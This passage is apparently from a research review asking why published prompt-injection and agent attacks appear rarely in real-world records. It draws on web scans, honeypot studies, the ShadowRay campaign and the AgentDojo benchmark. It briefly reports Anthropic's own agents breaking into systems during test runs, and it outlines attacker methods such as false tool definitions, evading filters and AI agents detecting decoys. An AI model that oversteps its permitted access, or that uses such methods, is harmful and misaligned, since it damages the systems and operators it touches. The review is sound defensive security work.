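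None of these scans covers private email, where an attack like EchoLeak would arrive. Common Crawl also misses most social media and pages that require a login. Khodayari and colleagues note that a malicious site could show its injection only to certain AI agents and give everyone else a harmless page. Their search could also miss injections in other languages or unfamiliar wording. The scans are good evidence that crude injections outnumber attempts at theft on the open web, but an attacker seeking one company's files has little reason to put instructions on a public page.

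### What attackers do to decoys

A decoy system, or honeypot, looks like a real target but contains nothing valuable, so its owner can record everything visitors do. Decoys can reveal attempted attacks, and sometimes show that an attack works, without putting a customer at risk.

*OllamaDrama* (2026) describes a decoy that imitated a language-model server left open to the internet. Visitors attempted attacks in nine of the ten categories on OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications. Some combined role-play prompts with false tool definitions to try to get the model to probe a network. The decoy recorded no prompt injections hidden in outside material and no visitors using it to attack third parties.

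The lack of recorded hidden injections is little evidence of how common they are. Attackers place them in web pages or emails for an AI system to read, while a decoy server mostly waits for people to contact it. To catch them, a researcher would need a decoy assistant that reads mail at an address attackers want to reach.

The security company Zenity also ran decoys across several cloud providers and regions. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* reports that attackers found them almost immediately. Some tried to use the exposed models for their own work at the owner's expense, and in one case somebody used a hijacked model to run a hacking agent against a live website. Attackers also tried to exploit newly published CVEs in AI software, sometimes within a day of publication. Zenity Labs gives no counts, so its account doesn't show how often these attacks occur.

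Together with Google's scan, this suggests that attackers read security research. They seem to exploit newly published flaws in AI software within a day, but Google saw no significant use of advanced data-theft prompts on the web months after researchers published them. An exposed server gives an attacker computing power as soon as the attack works, while a hidden instruction on a web page may never reach a suitable agent. The comparison is imperfect because criminals may be using those prompts in emails, which Google did not scan.

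Decoys can also miss attacks, because careful attackers may avoid them. The attackers they record may therefore be the less careful ones. AI agents can be good at spotting decoys. In *Say Shibboleth* (2026), an AI hacking agent correctly identified open-source decoys 97% of the time when given a list of clues, and 19% of the time without it.

### ShadowRay and a laboratory test

Colter and colleagues describe ShadowRay, a confirmed real-world campaign in which attackers spent seven months mining cryptocurrency on other people's servers through the AI software Ray. Zenity's decoys provide some independent support for this pattern, because they recorded other attackers trying to take over exposed AI systems for their computing power.

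AgentDojo, a test environment that Kumar and colleagues describe, is a typical laboratory test of prompt injection. It gives an agent ordinary tasks, plants an attacker's instructions in the material the agent reads, and checks whether the agent does something harmful with its tools. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases.

| Condition | ShadowRay | Typical laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
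| Access | Ray did not check who was submitting jobs, so anyone who could reach an exposed server could use it | The researcher places the instructions where the agent will read them |
| Defences | Security scans did not look for the weakness, because people disputed whether it was a flaw | The researcher chooses which defences to include |
| Repeated tries | The attackers had seven months and many servers | The researcher can repeat the test as often as the budget allows |
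| User involvement | None | The test gives the agent a task that leads it to the instructions |
| Cost and reward | No need to deceive a model, and an immediate reward in computing power | The researcher pays for running the model and needs only to show that the attack works |

Researchers and attackers differ most in what they count as success. A researcher may need an injection to work only a few times to publish it. The ShadowRay attackers needed servers they could keep using to make money, and they could get those without knowing how models behave.

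Laboratory tests can also make attacks look less dangerous than they are. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* reviewed 22 studies that had published material such as code or attack prompts, and found that the studies mostly tested single agents and seldom tested a defence against an attacker who knew about it and adapted. A criminal with seven months could learn what a company's filter blocks and rewrite the message to get past it.

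ShadowRay shows only how criminals attacked the software around a model. In the Chinese tax fraud, the criminals had to get past a facial recognition model, and they did so by hijacking the camera. This also fits the view that attackers look for the easiest way in, but two public cases cannot represent the attacks that never became public.

### Demonstrations and attacks that change places

People sometimes mistake a demonstration for an attack. In 2025 analysts announced PromptLock as ransomware that used AI, but it turned out to be a university prototype. Anyone who had added it to a database after the first announcement would have recorded a criminal attack that never took place. PromptLock used AI rather than targeting an AI system, but the same mistake can happen with attacks on AI systems. Code that demonstrates an attack has to do much of what a criminal's code would do, so someone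 who finds only the file may be unable to tell who wrote it.

Hidden instructions on websites present the same problem. A page that tells an AI agent to steal data might belong to a thief, a researcher or a prankster. The wording alone often doesn't show which, but the account or server that would receive the money or data may help.

Demonstrations can also harm outsiders. In one case, researchers' code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to take part. A record should therefore list an event's purpose separately from its outcome.

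### Which explanations the evidence supports

The evidence best supports the view that attackers prefer easy methods with a quick reward. Criminals used old tricks against the phishing detector, a hijacked camera against the tax system and an unprotected interface against Ray. Anyone can publish a prompt injection on the open web with little effort, yet few of the ones researchers have found try to steal anything.

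Limited access is a convincing explanation for classifiers such as spam filters and malware detectors, which attackers often cannot query freely. The explanation is much weaker for AI agents that read email or web pages, because outsiders can send or publish text for them to read. Access may still explain some of the gap, since a laboratory test guarantees that the agent reads the attacker's text and has something worth stealing.

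Defences also reduce the number of successful attacks. Khodayari and colleagues found that the commercial models they tested rarely followed injections, and Wang and colleagues found the same for the current models they tested when replicating published attacks. But vendors don't claim to have solved the problem. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that prompt injection is not something "you 'solve' and move on" from.

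The effect of defences is hard to separate from the effect of the effort an attack takes. If a defence blocks 99 attacks out of 100, an attacker has to make about 100 attempts for each success, which makes phishing more attractive by comparison. The public would then see few attempts as well as few successes. If vendors took this as proof that criminals weren't interested and relaxed their defences, attacks might increase.

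Attacks that nobody noticed or that victims kept quiet are even harder to assess. EchoLeak showed that a theft through an AI assistant could happen without any sign visible to the victim, and Anthropic found break-ins by its own agents only when it searched its stored test runs. Grosse and colleagues' anonymous reports show that some incidents stay within companies. These examples make hidden attacks more plausible, but they don't show how many occur. The absence of such attacks from the public record could also mean that they are rare.

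Companies that run email services could do the most to explain why demonstrations outnumber recorded attacks. They could search a fixed sample of old messages for hidden instructions, count how many their filters had blocked, and check the AI assistants' logs to see what happened when the rest got through. Finding almost no serious attempts would suggest that attackers prefer other methods, at least for now. Finding many blocked attempts would show that the defences were working. Finding successful attacks in the logs would mean that operators had either missed them or known about them and said nothing, and the companies' incident files should show which.
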